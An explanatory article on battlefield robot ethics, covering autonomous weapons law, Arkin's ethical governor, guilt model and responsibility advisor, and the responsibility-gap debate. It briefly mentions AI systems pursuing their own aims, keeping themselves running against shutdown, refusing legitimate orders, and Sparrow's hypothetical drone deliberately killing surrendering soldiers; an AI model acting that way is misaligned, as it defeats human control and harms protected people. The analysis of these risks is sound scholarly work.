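# Battlefield robot ethics and why AGI safety research sets it apart

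## Armed robots, the laws of war and two fields of AI research

Battlefield robot ethics is the study of how to keep armed robots within the laws of war, the treaties and customs that limit how armies may fight (also called international humanitarian law). The field developed in the United States in the mid-2000s. Its best-known figure is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who designed an "ethical governor", a software check between a robot's controller and its weapons that blocks forbidden shots. In the same decade, another group of researchers began to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can work at or above human level across most domains, including new ones. Their field, AGI safety, has mostly left out work like Arkin's. Whether that makes sense depends a good deal on what the law requires of an armed robot and how general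 the robot's AI is.

### Autonomous weapons and piloted drones

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service points out that states have not agreed on a definition. The Pentagon's definition depends on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is, so a technologically simple weapon can be autonomous. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses a definition that includes mines and some close-in defence systems that shoot down incoming missiles. These weapons strike whatever matches a target profile, such as a weight, a heat signature or the shape of a type of vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or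 where.

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), human operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station and then choose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. It hit a wall on the way in. Ukrainian investigators found that drones from this and other attacks in the city had no antennas and carried a commercial Nvidia minicomputer. The chip was not encrypted, so the investigators could read which kinds of object the software was looking for.

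Pilots steer most drones in the same war by radio or fibre-optic cable and pick the targets, which is one reason why, as Kramer reports, the pilots have themselves become prime targets. The drone may still do a lot of the flying itself. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could correct their course after losing the radio link and detonate without a command, but operators had selected the final targets on their screens. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* uses the raid to show how small the difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can only engage targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. That wording does not rule out counting the tanks at a single named gas station as such a group, which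 would make the Zaporizhzhia drone semi-autonomous too. This reading seems a stretch, since the drone was matching a general category of object and no person had picked out the tank.

Until recently, militaries mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a human supervisor who could call off the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross sees those limits loosening and wants a treaty to make them legally binding. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and those whose effects users cannot predict. In November 2026, a UN conference failed to agree on a mandate for a treaty because of American and Russian opposition, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

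### What the laws of war require

Suppose an enemy convoy of four armoured personnel carriers and two ordinary trucks halts on a road 200 metres from a working hospital. The enemy army took the trucks from a local builder to move soldiers to the front. May an armed drone circling overhead attack the convoy?

The drone's operators must first meet the duty of discrimination (also called distinction), which requires them to tell combatants from civilians and attack only combatants. The duty also covers objects. Operators may attack only military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. The personnel carriers are easy to classify because they are military objectives "by nature", in the ICRC's terms. The trucks are military objectives only by use, while they carry soldiers, and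 become civilian again once the builder has them back. A target profile that fits them will also fit the trucks of families fleeing the fighting. People are harder still to classify, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded gains protection within seconds, and a man laying down his rifle can look much the same to a sensor as a man about to shoulder it.

*Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals* (Rao and Breitegger, 2025) explains that the hospital can lose its protection only in narrow cases of military misuse, and even then the attacker must give a warning and time for the misuse to stop. Chatham House, the London policy institute, reads the law to mean that if enemy fighters were shooting from the east wing, only that wing would become a military objective. In this case nobody is shooting from the hospital, so the drone may not aim at any part of it.

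An attack on the carriers might still damage the hospital by accident. The rule of proportionality requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military gain. The attack does not become unlawful just because the blast would break windows in the wards, but the attacker has to count that harm. The attacker also has to count foreseeable indirect harm, such as patients who die because the explosion cut the power. Only a "concrete and direct" military advantage can be weighed against this harm, which excludes speculative ones. Lawfulness depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, and the law gives no formula for weighing patients against personnel carriers. Arkin also treats the choice of weapon as a matter of proportionality. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (Weng, 2017), an interview with the legal scholar Yueh-Hsuan Weng, he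 describes looking for the weapon that is sufficient to destroy the target and does no more damage around it than necessary.

The gain from an attack depends on military necessity, which here means how much the attack matters to a legitimate military aim. Attacking the convoy matters a lot if it is bringing ammunition to a battle that starts tonight. If the carriers have broken down and are waiting for a tow, the attack matters much less, and the same expected damage to the hospital might be excessive. The vehicles themselves are the same in both cases, so a camera is not much help in judging necessity. In Arkin's design, a person assigns the military necessity of each target in advance.

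Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when and how force may be used in a given mission. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what the law forbids. A commander might prohibit every strike within 500 metres of a hospital, which would rule out attacking the convoy where it stands, regardless of proportionality. Orders might also set a kill zone and forbid firing outside it, as in Arkin's simulations of armed aircraft. Rules of engagement are the easiest of the four for a computer to handle, because distances and map boundaries are already numbers.

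The operator of a piloted drone can look at the road again just before firing. The ICRC argues that a commander using an autonomous drone must judge every possible strike when activating it, for the whole area and period in which it will be active. Before it fires, the convoy may drive up to the hospital gate, or an ambulance may pull in behind it. The ICRC concludes that commanders can make such a forecast only under strict limits on targets and surroundings. Arkin, who is far more hopeful about these machines, told Weng that he would use them only in "very narrow" situations, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and not in counter-insurgency. Both are describing a constrained domain, a setting whose tasks, situations and rules are limited and largely written down in advance.

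### Machine ethics and AGI safety

Arkin's work belongs to machine ethics, which is research on making machines follow moral rules or make moral judgments. The field formed in the 2000s out of a practical worry that machines were taking over decisions from people without having anything like those people's moral standards. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, give drivers, credit assessors, doctors and soldiers as examples, and quote the computer scientist Rosalind Picard: "the greater the freedom of a machine, the more it will need moral standards". Some researchers also pursued the field because they thought that having to write an ethical theory as a program would show philosophers what the theory really says. A few expected that robots might one day behave better than people, as Arkin hopes they will on the battlefield.

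The field produced prototypes as well as essays. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They also report a 2005 classification that is still useful. Top-down systems start from a moral theory or a set of rules, bottom-up systems learn from examples, and hybrids do some of both. A robot that checks its shots against the laws of war is mostly top-down, because other people have already decided what is right and the programmer's job is to make the machine comply.

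AGI safety is research on preventing very capable general AI systems from acting against human interests. It began largely outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and was soon writing about how to build what he called "Friendly AI". He worried that a machine much more intelligent than people would pursue a goal its makers had specified badly. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system reason to gather resources and to keep itself running, since it can do little towards the goal once switched off. Such a system could harm people without being hostile to them. His argument has stayed central to the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* lists the general worry that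 AI and robotics "may end the era of human control on Earth" as more fundamental than the usual concerns about a new technology.

Researchers in the two fields therefore started out worrying about different failures. A machine ethicist in 2006 would probably have pictured a robot that shoots a surrendering soldier because nobody had programmed it not to, whereas an AGI safety researcher would have pictured a system that fully understood what its makers wanted but had other aims and was too capable for anyone to stop.

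This rests on a distinction between kinds of AI. Narrow AI is built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as the software that looks for propane tanks. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks it was not specifically built for, from drafting a letter to debugging a program. AGI would have to work at human level or above across most domains, including ones that were new to it. General-purpose models barely figured in the debates of the 2000s, and they blur what was then a simple contrast between narrow and general AI. They have also reached the military. Just Security mentions a dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

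Generality and autonomy are separate properties that are easy to confuse. A mine is fully autonomous but contains no AI, while a chatbot may be very general yet able only to produce text. The laws of war bear on autonomy over the use of force. AGI safety research has focused mainly on generality and capability, on the assumption that these make a system's behavior hard to foresee and correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers some support for this when it calls systems for a narrow set of tasks less likely to cause new issues than "more flexible and autonomous" ones. But that phrase combines the two properties, and an armed robot may well have only one of them.

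### How the battlefield work began

Arkin traces his interest to the first international symposium on roboethics, in 2004. He told Weng that the meeting introduced him to the Geneva Conventions and to the Vatican's views on ethical interactions. Robots were also leaving the laboratory at the time, after decades in which little had worked well enough to matter. Roboticists now had to ask who was responsible for what their machines would do, and Arkin decided that he was partly responsible.

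In 2006 he proposed a project to the US Army Research Office and received $300,000 over three years. He spent the first year surveying military people, roboticists and policymakers about their views on lethal autonomous robots, the second designing a system, and the third building and testing a prototype. He recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* that the project was "a hard sell". When he raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting, he was surprised that nobody laughed him out of the room. The grant was far smaller than any he had previously received from the Defense Department, and he thought this might reflect the department's level of enthusiasm. He got little or no feedback after he submitted the results.

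The Office of Naval Research funded a broader study at California Polytechnic State University, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008). It noted that Congress had demanded that a third of deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015, yet the Pentagon's plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics". The study's stated purpose was to guide the research responsibly, not to hold it up. Lin, Bekey and Abney adopted Arkin's standard that an armed robot need not be morally perfect but must behave better than human soldiers, especially by committing fewer war crimes. They thought this a low bar, given how often soldiers break the rules.

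Lin and colleagues also listed risks. Some are particular to war, such as governments starting wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. Others could have come from an AGI safety paper of the same year, such as serious malfunction and "robots gone wild", or a machine refusing an otherwise legitimate order.

Even so, writers on both sides have kept the two literatures apart. Tolmeijer and colleagues left Friendly AI out of their survey, in a footnote, because it was theoretical. Writers on AGI safety have excluded military machine ethics just as explicitly, on the ground that it deals with a narrow and constrained case. The first exclusion is easy to understand, since the survey covers working systems. The second is odder, since research on robots built to kill seems relevant to a field about dangerous AI.

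## Arkin's proposal: a robot that checks each shot against the laws of war

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin claims that a robot could act "more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing", though he does not claim it could behave perfectly in war. He assumes that wars will continue and that armies will eventually send autonomous robots to fight in them. After reviewing surveys and histories of soldiers' misconduct, he also thinks it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the laws of war in the horror of battle, however good their training.

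### Six reasons to expect better behavior

Arkin gives six reasons why robots might do better than human soldiers. The first is that a robot need not be designed to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who cannot tell whether an approaching car holds a family or a bomb may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot could wait, or drive up to the car, and its commander could accept losing it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, go further and argue that an ethical armed robot must value civilian lives above its own continued existence. But they allow it to defend soldiers under attack, so a robot working alongside soldiers would still face much of the same pressure to shoot early. Physical safety also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Arkin himself points to well-documented abuses of Predator and Reaper drones, whose operators can sit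 half a world away from their targets.

Designers can also leave out anger, fear and frustration, which cloud soldiers' judgment and sometimes lead them to commit crimes. A related reason is "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin says this probably played a part when the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thinks robots need not have the same weakness. This claim is less obvious than the one about anger, because a program that sorts everything it detects into a fixed list of classes also forces new evidence into old categories, even without stress.

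Two more reasons are forecasts about perception. Arkin expected robots to carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that penetrates walls and instruments that pick up sound or ground vibrations, and to combine information from many distant sources faster than any person could before firing. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could watch how everyone behaves, report violations and perhaps deter some of them just by being there. This is a decent argument for putting a camera in the team, but it doesn't require an armed robot.

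### How the governor stores the rules

These advantages don't make a robot lawful, so Arkin proposes an ethical governor, which Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* as largely a "bolt-on component". They took the name from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within set bounds. The controller chooses targets, and the governor then allows, changes or blocks each shot.

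The formal condition is short. Let ρ be any response that the robot is about to carry out, and let U be the set of all unethical lethal responses. In slightly simplified notation, the governor has to ensure that

for every ρ, ρ ∉ U.

If a proposed shot belongs to U, the governor must replace it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response ∅, which means not shooting. Arkin presented this part of the work at the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence in Memphis in March 2008 (Arkin 2009, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army). The organisers evidently considered it relevant to AGI.

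The condition is easy to write down, and nearly all the difficulty is in determining whether a given shot belongs to U. In an interview published by the Italian Fondazione Bassetti, Arkin explained that he starts by assuming the robot may carry a weapon but may never use it on its own. He then writes down the conditions under which the law forbids an attack. Finally, he adds a bare minimum of situations in which the robot should fire, all of which existing technology could clearly recognise.

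Each of these rules is a "constraint", a small record with seven fields. One of the published examples protects cultural property. Its type is "prohibition" (the alternative is "obligation") and its origin is the laws of war. A flag shows that it is active on the current mission. There is a short description and a longer one, both for human readers, and a field for the class of rule, such as discrimination or proportionality, which determines the order in which the software applies the rules. The last field contains the logical form, which is the part the computer evaluates:

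TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" here means that the robot has identified the target with enough confidence. If both halves are true, the prohibition applies and the robot may not shoot. The logic is very simple. Arkin told Weng in the Robohub interview that it does not have to be deep because the rules are already so explicit in many cases. Arkin and colleagues thought that health care, or closer relationships between people and robots, would need deontic logic, a richer logic for reasoning about duties and permissions.

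The governor keeps rules from the laws of war in long-term memory and the rules of engagement for a particular mission in short-term memory. A commander can therefore tighten the orders for one mission without changing the long-term rules. Changing those requires "two-key" permission, so that no one can do it alone. Someone still has to write the long-term rules, and an error in them would carry over into every mission.

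Before applying any of these rules, the robot must identify the objects it detects. Its perceptual system describes each object as a pair (p, λ), where p is a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ is the system's certainty. Mission planners set a threshold τ for each class. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of course slides on Arkin's 2009 book, states that the response is ∅ if λ < τ.

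If τ were 0.95, for instance, the robot would hold fire on a truck that it classed as an enemy vehicle with 0.90 certainty, though it might move to get a better view. Even if its certainties were perfectly accurate, the robot would still be wrong about one in twenty of the targets that only just reached 0.95.

### From a proposed shot to permission to fire

The governor evaluates a shot only while people have authorised lethal force, there is a military necessity for it, and somebody has accepted responsibility. When the controller proposes a shot, an evidence generator turns sensor readings, map data and the proposal into logical assertions, such as "the target is within a kill zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility". The generator posts them on a "blackboard", an area of memory that the rest of the governor can read.

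The generator recomputes the assertions for every new proposal. If an ambulance has pulled in behind an enemy convoy since the last proposal, the governor can take that into account, provided the sensors detected the ambulance and the software recognised it.

An interpreter then compares the assertions with all the active constraints, starting with the prohibitions. Every one of them must be false, so a single violation blocks the shot. Next come the obligations, of which at least one must be true. If the shot gets this far, the governor looks for a proportionate way to carry it out. The whole test is roughly

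permission to fire = (λ ≥ τ) AND (no prohibition is true) AND (at least one obligation is true) AND (the expected harm is proportionate).

The first published version of the main program loop had no branch for a shot that failed the proportionality check, although the accompanying text described one. Arkin and colleagues included the branch in a later version.

In this design, the robot's "obligations" to kill are an extra restriction. Even when no rule forbids a shot, the robot may fire only if the mission's orders call for it. Arkin and colleagues chose this partly for accountability, because the operator can read in advance exactly which targets the robot has orders to attack. The robot also checks the prohibitions first, so the law takes priority over those orders. If a commander entered an obligation to destroy every enemy vehicle, the robot still could not fire at a vehicle when doing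 so would mean attacking a hospital.

The last part of the governor is the "lethality permitter", the gate between the controller and the weapons. If any check fails, the permitter turns the proposed action into a nonlethal one, and the rule responsible is reported to the robot's planning software and its commander. When a target has surrendered or is wounded, the program also reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner.

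### The funeral in the cemetery

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, the laboratory's own software for planning and simulating robot missions. In the two simulations described here, an autonomous fixed-wing drone follows a set route over two kill zones, looking for groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The programmers set the controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

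In the first simulation, the drone finds a "muster", or gathering, of enemy soldiers at a funeral. The controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator posts four assertions: the target is in a kill zone, the drone has identified it, it is a muster, and it is close to a cultural landmark. The governor classifies a cemetery as a cultural landmark, so both conditions of the cultural property rule are met, and the permitter blocks the shot before the search for a proportionate weapon begins.

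The governor got the right result here because the mourners were in a cemetery, not because they were mourners. If they had gathered in an open field inside the kill zone, this prohibition would not have applied, and their safety would have depended on whether the drone could tell soldiers from relatives.

The simulation follows a real event. In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The software therefore reproduced a decision that people had already made correctly. That is a sensible first test, but it doesn't show whether robots would do better than soldiers.

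### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

In the second, harder simulation, the drone identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and one mission obligation is that "enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor therefore has to find a weapon and a release position that keep harm to civilians within permitted limits.

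For this it uses a table of weapon statistics. The numbers are hypothetical, and Arkin's group made them up for the demonstration.

| Weapon | Effectiveness against a convoy of 2–4 vehicles | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
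| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

A second table, also hypothetical, links a target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5, to the collateral damage that the governor allows. The governor allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The law contains no such scale, and the top level is hard to reconcile with it, since even a very important target does not justify excessive harm. The targets in this mission have a necessity of 2.

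The search starts with the most effective weapon, the GBU-12. The program considers the release positions from which the bomb would destroy the convoy and discards any that would break a prohibition. It estimates the "carnage" for each remaining position, a total covering damage to buildings and human casualties, and keeps the position with the least. If that amount is acceptable for a target of this importance, the search ends. If not, the program tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the drone does not fire.

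In the simulation, the governor rejected one position because it would have put the hospital within the radius of structural damage, violating the prohibition on attacking hospitals. It also rejected any position that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be disproportionate. Eventually it found a position that spared both buildings but left the taxi within range of the blast. The governor classified the possible deaths of the people in the taxi as low collateral damage and permitted the attack.

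The program considers weapons one at a time, finds the least harmful position for each, and returns the first weapon that passes, even if a later one would do less harm. In this case it never tried the Hellfire, whose radius of harm to noncombatants is 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the weapon it chose. Unless the taxi was almost touching the convoy, a Hellfire would probably not have harmed the people in it.

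The Hellfire would also have been much more likely to fail. According to the table, one missile has a 20 percent chance of destroying the convoy. If the shots were independent, firing all four would raise the chance to about 59 percent (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59). The choice was then between a 90 percent chance of success with possible civilian deaths and a 59 percent chance with probably none. Many officers might prefer the missiles for a target of low importance, but the algorithm never compares the two options.

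The search stops at the first acceptable weapon, which falls short of Arkin's own aims. Arkin and colleagues base the search on the "principle of double intention", which they take from the political theorist Michael Walzer. The older principle of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, as long as they are proportionate. Walzer also requires the attacker to try to reduce those deaths as far as possible. The program could easily be made to test all the weapons, but somebody would then have to decide how much chance of success to give up to save a life. Without that figure, a program that simply minimised harm would select the chain gun, which almost never works.

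The governor's treatment of the hospital is also odd. It is stricter than the law because it forbids any structural damage to the hospital, whereas the law allows some accidental damage if it is proportionate. But it may be too lenient about the danger to people inside. The GBU-12 harms noncombatants up to 2,000 feet away but damages buildings only within 500 feet. On these figures, a direct hit on a convoy 200 metres (about 650 feet) from the hospital would leave the building undamaged, yet everyone inside would be well within the radius for casualties. Perhaps the programmers assumed that walls protect people. The published account of the simulation mentions possible deaths only in the taxi.

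### Building restraint into the controller

In the simulations, the controller tried to attack every enemy it found and the governor had to stop it. Arkin intended a real robot to also have "ethical behavioral control", which would prevent the controller from proposing unlawful shots in the first place. Briggs's slides extend the comparison with the steam engine, likening this to not shoveling too much coal to begin with.

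A robot of this type runs several behaviors at once, such as avoiding obstacles, following a route and engaging targets. Each behavior β turns a stimulus s into a response β(s), and the controller combines the responses into one action. The governor checks only that final action. Ethical behavioral control constrains each behavior separately, requiring that β(s) not be an unethical lethal response for any stimulus s. Using both would give the robot two layers of protection, so a fault in the governor would matter less.

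Ethical behavioral control remained a sketch. Briggs quotes Arkin as saying that his thoughts on it were "just that: initial thoughts", and that it would need more research before general use. The final report to the Army lists prototypes of the governor, the guilt mechanism and the responsibility advisor, but none of ethical behavioral control.

### A model of guilt

The governor relies on forecasts, which can be wrong. Arkin therefore added an "ethical adaptor", which restricts the robot's weapons after an attack does more damage than expected. The adaptor does this using a number that Arkin calls guilt, though he and his colleagues say that the robot does not feel anything. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin explains that he chose guilt because psychologists credit it with producing constructive changes in behavior.

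After each attack, the robot estimates the actual damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. It compares the result with the governor's forecast. If d is the actual damage of some kind, d̂ the forecast and t a tolerance, guilt increases when d − d̂ > t. Criticism from an operator can also increase it. The amount comes from

guilt = a × (β − θ), where β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + c.

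Here θ is a threshold for the individual robot and c is an adjustment that the operator supplies. The four β terms measure friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, noncombatant casualties beyond the number allowed for a target of that importance, and damage to civilian buildings beyond the amount allowed for such a target. Each σ is the weight of one term. The factor a is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

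The formula adapts a 2003 model by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, who used a × (β − θ) to calculate how likely a person is to feel guilty. In their model, this expression equals the logarithm of the odds of feeling guilty, so the odds are even when β equals θ. Arkin's group dropped the logarithm and treated the expression as an amount of guilt.

In the published example, an uncrewed helicopter carries GBU bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun on a mission of medium importance. It bombs an enemy unit after forecasting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects that a nearby civilian building is badly damaged. The weights for the four terms are infinity, 1, 50 and 25, and the adaptor calculates

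0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75.

(Ordinary arithmetic gives no value for 0 × ∞, which the designers evidently count as zero. They also leave out θ and c.)

Guilt has a maximum of 100 and never decreases during a mission. The adaptor disables each class of weapon at its own limit, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. A total of 57.75 is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter continues with its Hellfires, attacks a second target and again causes more civilian casualties than forecast. Guilt now reaches the maximum, and the adaptor disables every weapon. The helicopter may still do reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission after the helicopter returns.

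The design is cautious because the robot can only become less dangerous as its mistakes accumulate. The guilt formula is more questionable. Of the 57.75 points, only 1.5 come from the two deaths themselves. The other 56.25 come from damage beyond what the robot had forecast and what the target's importance allowed. If the governor had correctly forecast the deaths, as it did with the possible deaths in the taxi, there would have been no gap between forecast and outcome to increase guilt.

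The importance of the mission also seems to count twice. It helps determine how much damage is excessive, and then the factor a reduces the guilt for any excess. With the same deaths and the same excess, the total would be 77 on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance. Arkin and colleagues call the weights arbitrary placeholders, so the exact totals shouldn't be taken too seriously, but the double counting comes from the formula itself.

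### The responsibility advisor

The last part of the design is a "responsibility advisor", software that makes operators explicitly accept responsibility before a mission and whenever they override the governor. Arkin and colleagues included it to answer critics of autonomous weapons, who had warned of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

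The procedure before a mission has five steps. The operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, which the system verifies. The operator then chooses a mission from a list that a commander has approved. Next, the advisor displays the mission's obligations one at a time, along with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept each one. The advisor then displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

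This scheme assigns responsibility not only to operators but also to the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into a form the computer can use. That seems right, because a badly written rule could cause more harm than a careless operator. Arkin and colleagues note that unclear rules of engagement have already contributed to unlawful killings by human soldiers and to needless deaths among those soldiers.

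Operators can override the governor's decisions. If the governor permits a shot, one operator can cancel it immediately, which Arkin compared to "a big red button" in his interview with Communications of the ACM. Overriding a refusal is deliberately much harder. The advisor shows the operator each rule that the shot would violate, and the operator must acknowledge them one by one. Two authorised people must then send separate codes, neither of which may come from the robot. The system reports the override to military lawyers and to international authorities. From then on, the robot counts as an extension of the soldiers who control it, not as autonomous, and they are responsible for what it does.

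Arkin and colleagues had doubts about including this second kind of override. They justified it with Walzer's argument that a leader facing an "imminent catastrophe" might have to break the laws of war and accept the guilt for doing so. But they also wrote that it might be wise to leave it out, so that the system could only err on the side of not firing. The override makes the governor closer to an insistent warning than to a barrier, because it lets two officers who agree use the advisor to order a war crime, which nobody could do without it.

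In a modest test of the advisor, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and tried to start two missions. One was the funeral in the cemetery, for which the advisor correctly displayed both the obligation to attack enemy fighters and the prohibition on attacking them near cultural property. The other came from a video in which an Apache helicopter crew shot three insurgents who were planting a bomb, and the pilot was then told to kill the one who was only wounded. For this mission, the advisor displayed the relevant rules on prisoners and the laws of war. The test confirmed that the right text appeared on the screen, but left it to later experiments to determine whether operators would read it or behave differently afterwards.

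Arkin's group also wanted people to be able to inspect the robot's rules. They did not recommend neural-network-style learning for any of the ethical components, because people can't read what such a network has learned. Only the adaptor could change the rules, and only between missions, with the operator seeing every change beforehand. The restriction on learning does not extend to the perceptual system, which supplies the classes and certainties the governor depends on. Being able to inspect a rule about combatants is of limited use if nobody can inspect how the software identifies them.

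### Feasibility in simulation

Arkin reported to the Army in 2009 that he had completed all the project's goals. For the software, this meant working prototypes in MissionLab and videos of them in operation. The prototypes showed that a computer can store simplified versions of the laws of war, apply them to a proposed attack and withhold permission to fire. This was a useful result in the 2000s, when it was not obvious that anyone could turn these rules into a program. The simulations did not measure how often the governor would make mistakes in a real battle, and they included no human soldiers for comparison.

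The idea of checking a robot's actions against explicit rules has since spread beyond Arkin's drones. Arkin told Weng that his laboratory had developed an "intervening ethical governor" for health care. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* applies the check earlier. Its software tests whether human-approved mission orders are precise and free of contradictions, so that commanders can be confident the robot will follow their orders and do nothing they have forbidden.

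Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary" and listed several daunting problems, among them translating treaties into a form machines can use and making clear who is responsible for a robot. The most serious was telling combatants from noncombatants. The governor depends on the robot doing this and accurately estimating how likely it is to be right. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that existing technology could not achieve such accuracy in most situations, though they expected that faster computers, better sensors and data from many vantage points would eventually let robots outperform humans.

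In both simulations, the drone had correctly identified a real enemy, so neither tested what happens after a misidentification. Suppose the perceptual system mistakes a wedding party for a muster of enemy soldiers, with a certainty above τ. If the guests are inside a kill zone and far from any protected building, no prohibition applies, and the order to attack enemy musters creates an obligation to attack them. The search for a proportionate weapon would not protect the guests either, because the governor would count them as combatants.

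## The case for keeping the decision to kill with humans

Arkin set out to build an armed robot that could recognise lawful targets at least as reliably as soldiers can, with a governor that blocked every forbidden shot. Even if he succeeded, many people would still not want an army to use it. Some think it is wrong to let any machine decide to kill, however accurate it is. Others worry that governments would go to war more often if they had such robots.

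### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in 2004 in *The Responsibility Gap*, an article about machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, which is fair as long as they understand and can control it. Matthias argued that this stops being fair once a machine changes its own behavior through experience, because then neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do.

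Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. Perhaps its software calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An army may use a weapon only if it is fair to hold somebody responsible for the deaths it causes.
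2. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a machine's action only if that person could foresee or control it.
3. Nobody who designs or deploys a sufficiently autonomous weapon can foresee or control which targets it will choose.
4. Holding the machine itself responsible makes no sense, because nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore, armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that respect for the people an army kills, and for their families, requires at least that somebody answer for the deaths. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commander doesn't control each shot but are too young to be blamed themselves.

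The usual reply is command responsibility. International law already holds commanders responsible for their troops' crimes if they knew, or should have known, about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Soldiers are also unpredictable, yet armies are allowed to use them. But the doctrine doesn't apply neatly to machines, because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine has no criminal intent. It seems simpler to blame the commander directly, since an officer who launches a weapon without a good idea of what it will attack has already acted recklessly.

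That still leaves the officer who tested the weapon, limited its area of operation and had every reason to expect it to spare prisoners. Sparrow thinks that blaming this officer would be unfair. He may well be right, but it would also be unfair to blame an officer whose well-tested missile veers into a village, and few people think that this makes missiles impermissible. The disagreement is about whether the aircraft's choice is more like an accident, which may have no culprit, or a crime, which must have one. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller rejected Sparrow's emphasis on responsibility. They argued that what matters is whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, and that some autonomous weapons could.

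Arkin's responsibility advisor is meant to close the gap in advance by having operators explicitly accept responsibility. This works fairly well for the governor's rules, which the operator can read before the mission. The third premise is mostly false of those rules, since they are fixed and people wrote them, but it is much more plausible for the robot's perceptual system. Typing a name on a screen doesn't help the operator predict when the software will mistake a wedding for a gathering of soldiers, so it can't provide the foresight that the second premise requires.

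Strict liability offers a partial solution. Civil law often makes people pay for harm they could not have foreseen, for example when they keep a wild animal or use explosives. A state could accept the same liability for its autonomous weapons and compensate every victim, whoever was at fault. It would be harder to justify sending an officer to prison on that basis, so there would still be some deaths for which nobody deserves blame.

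### Whether a machine can respect the people it kills

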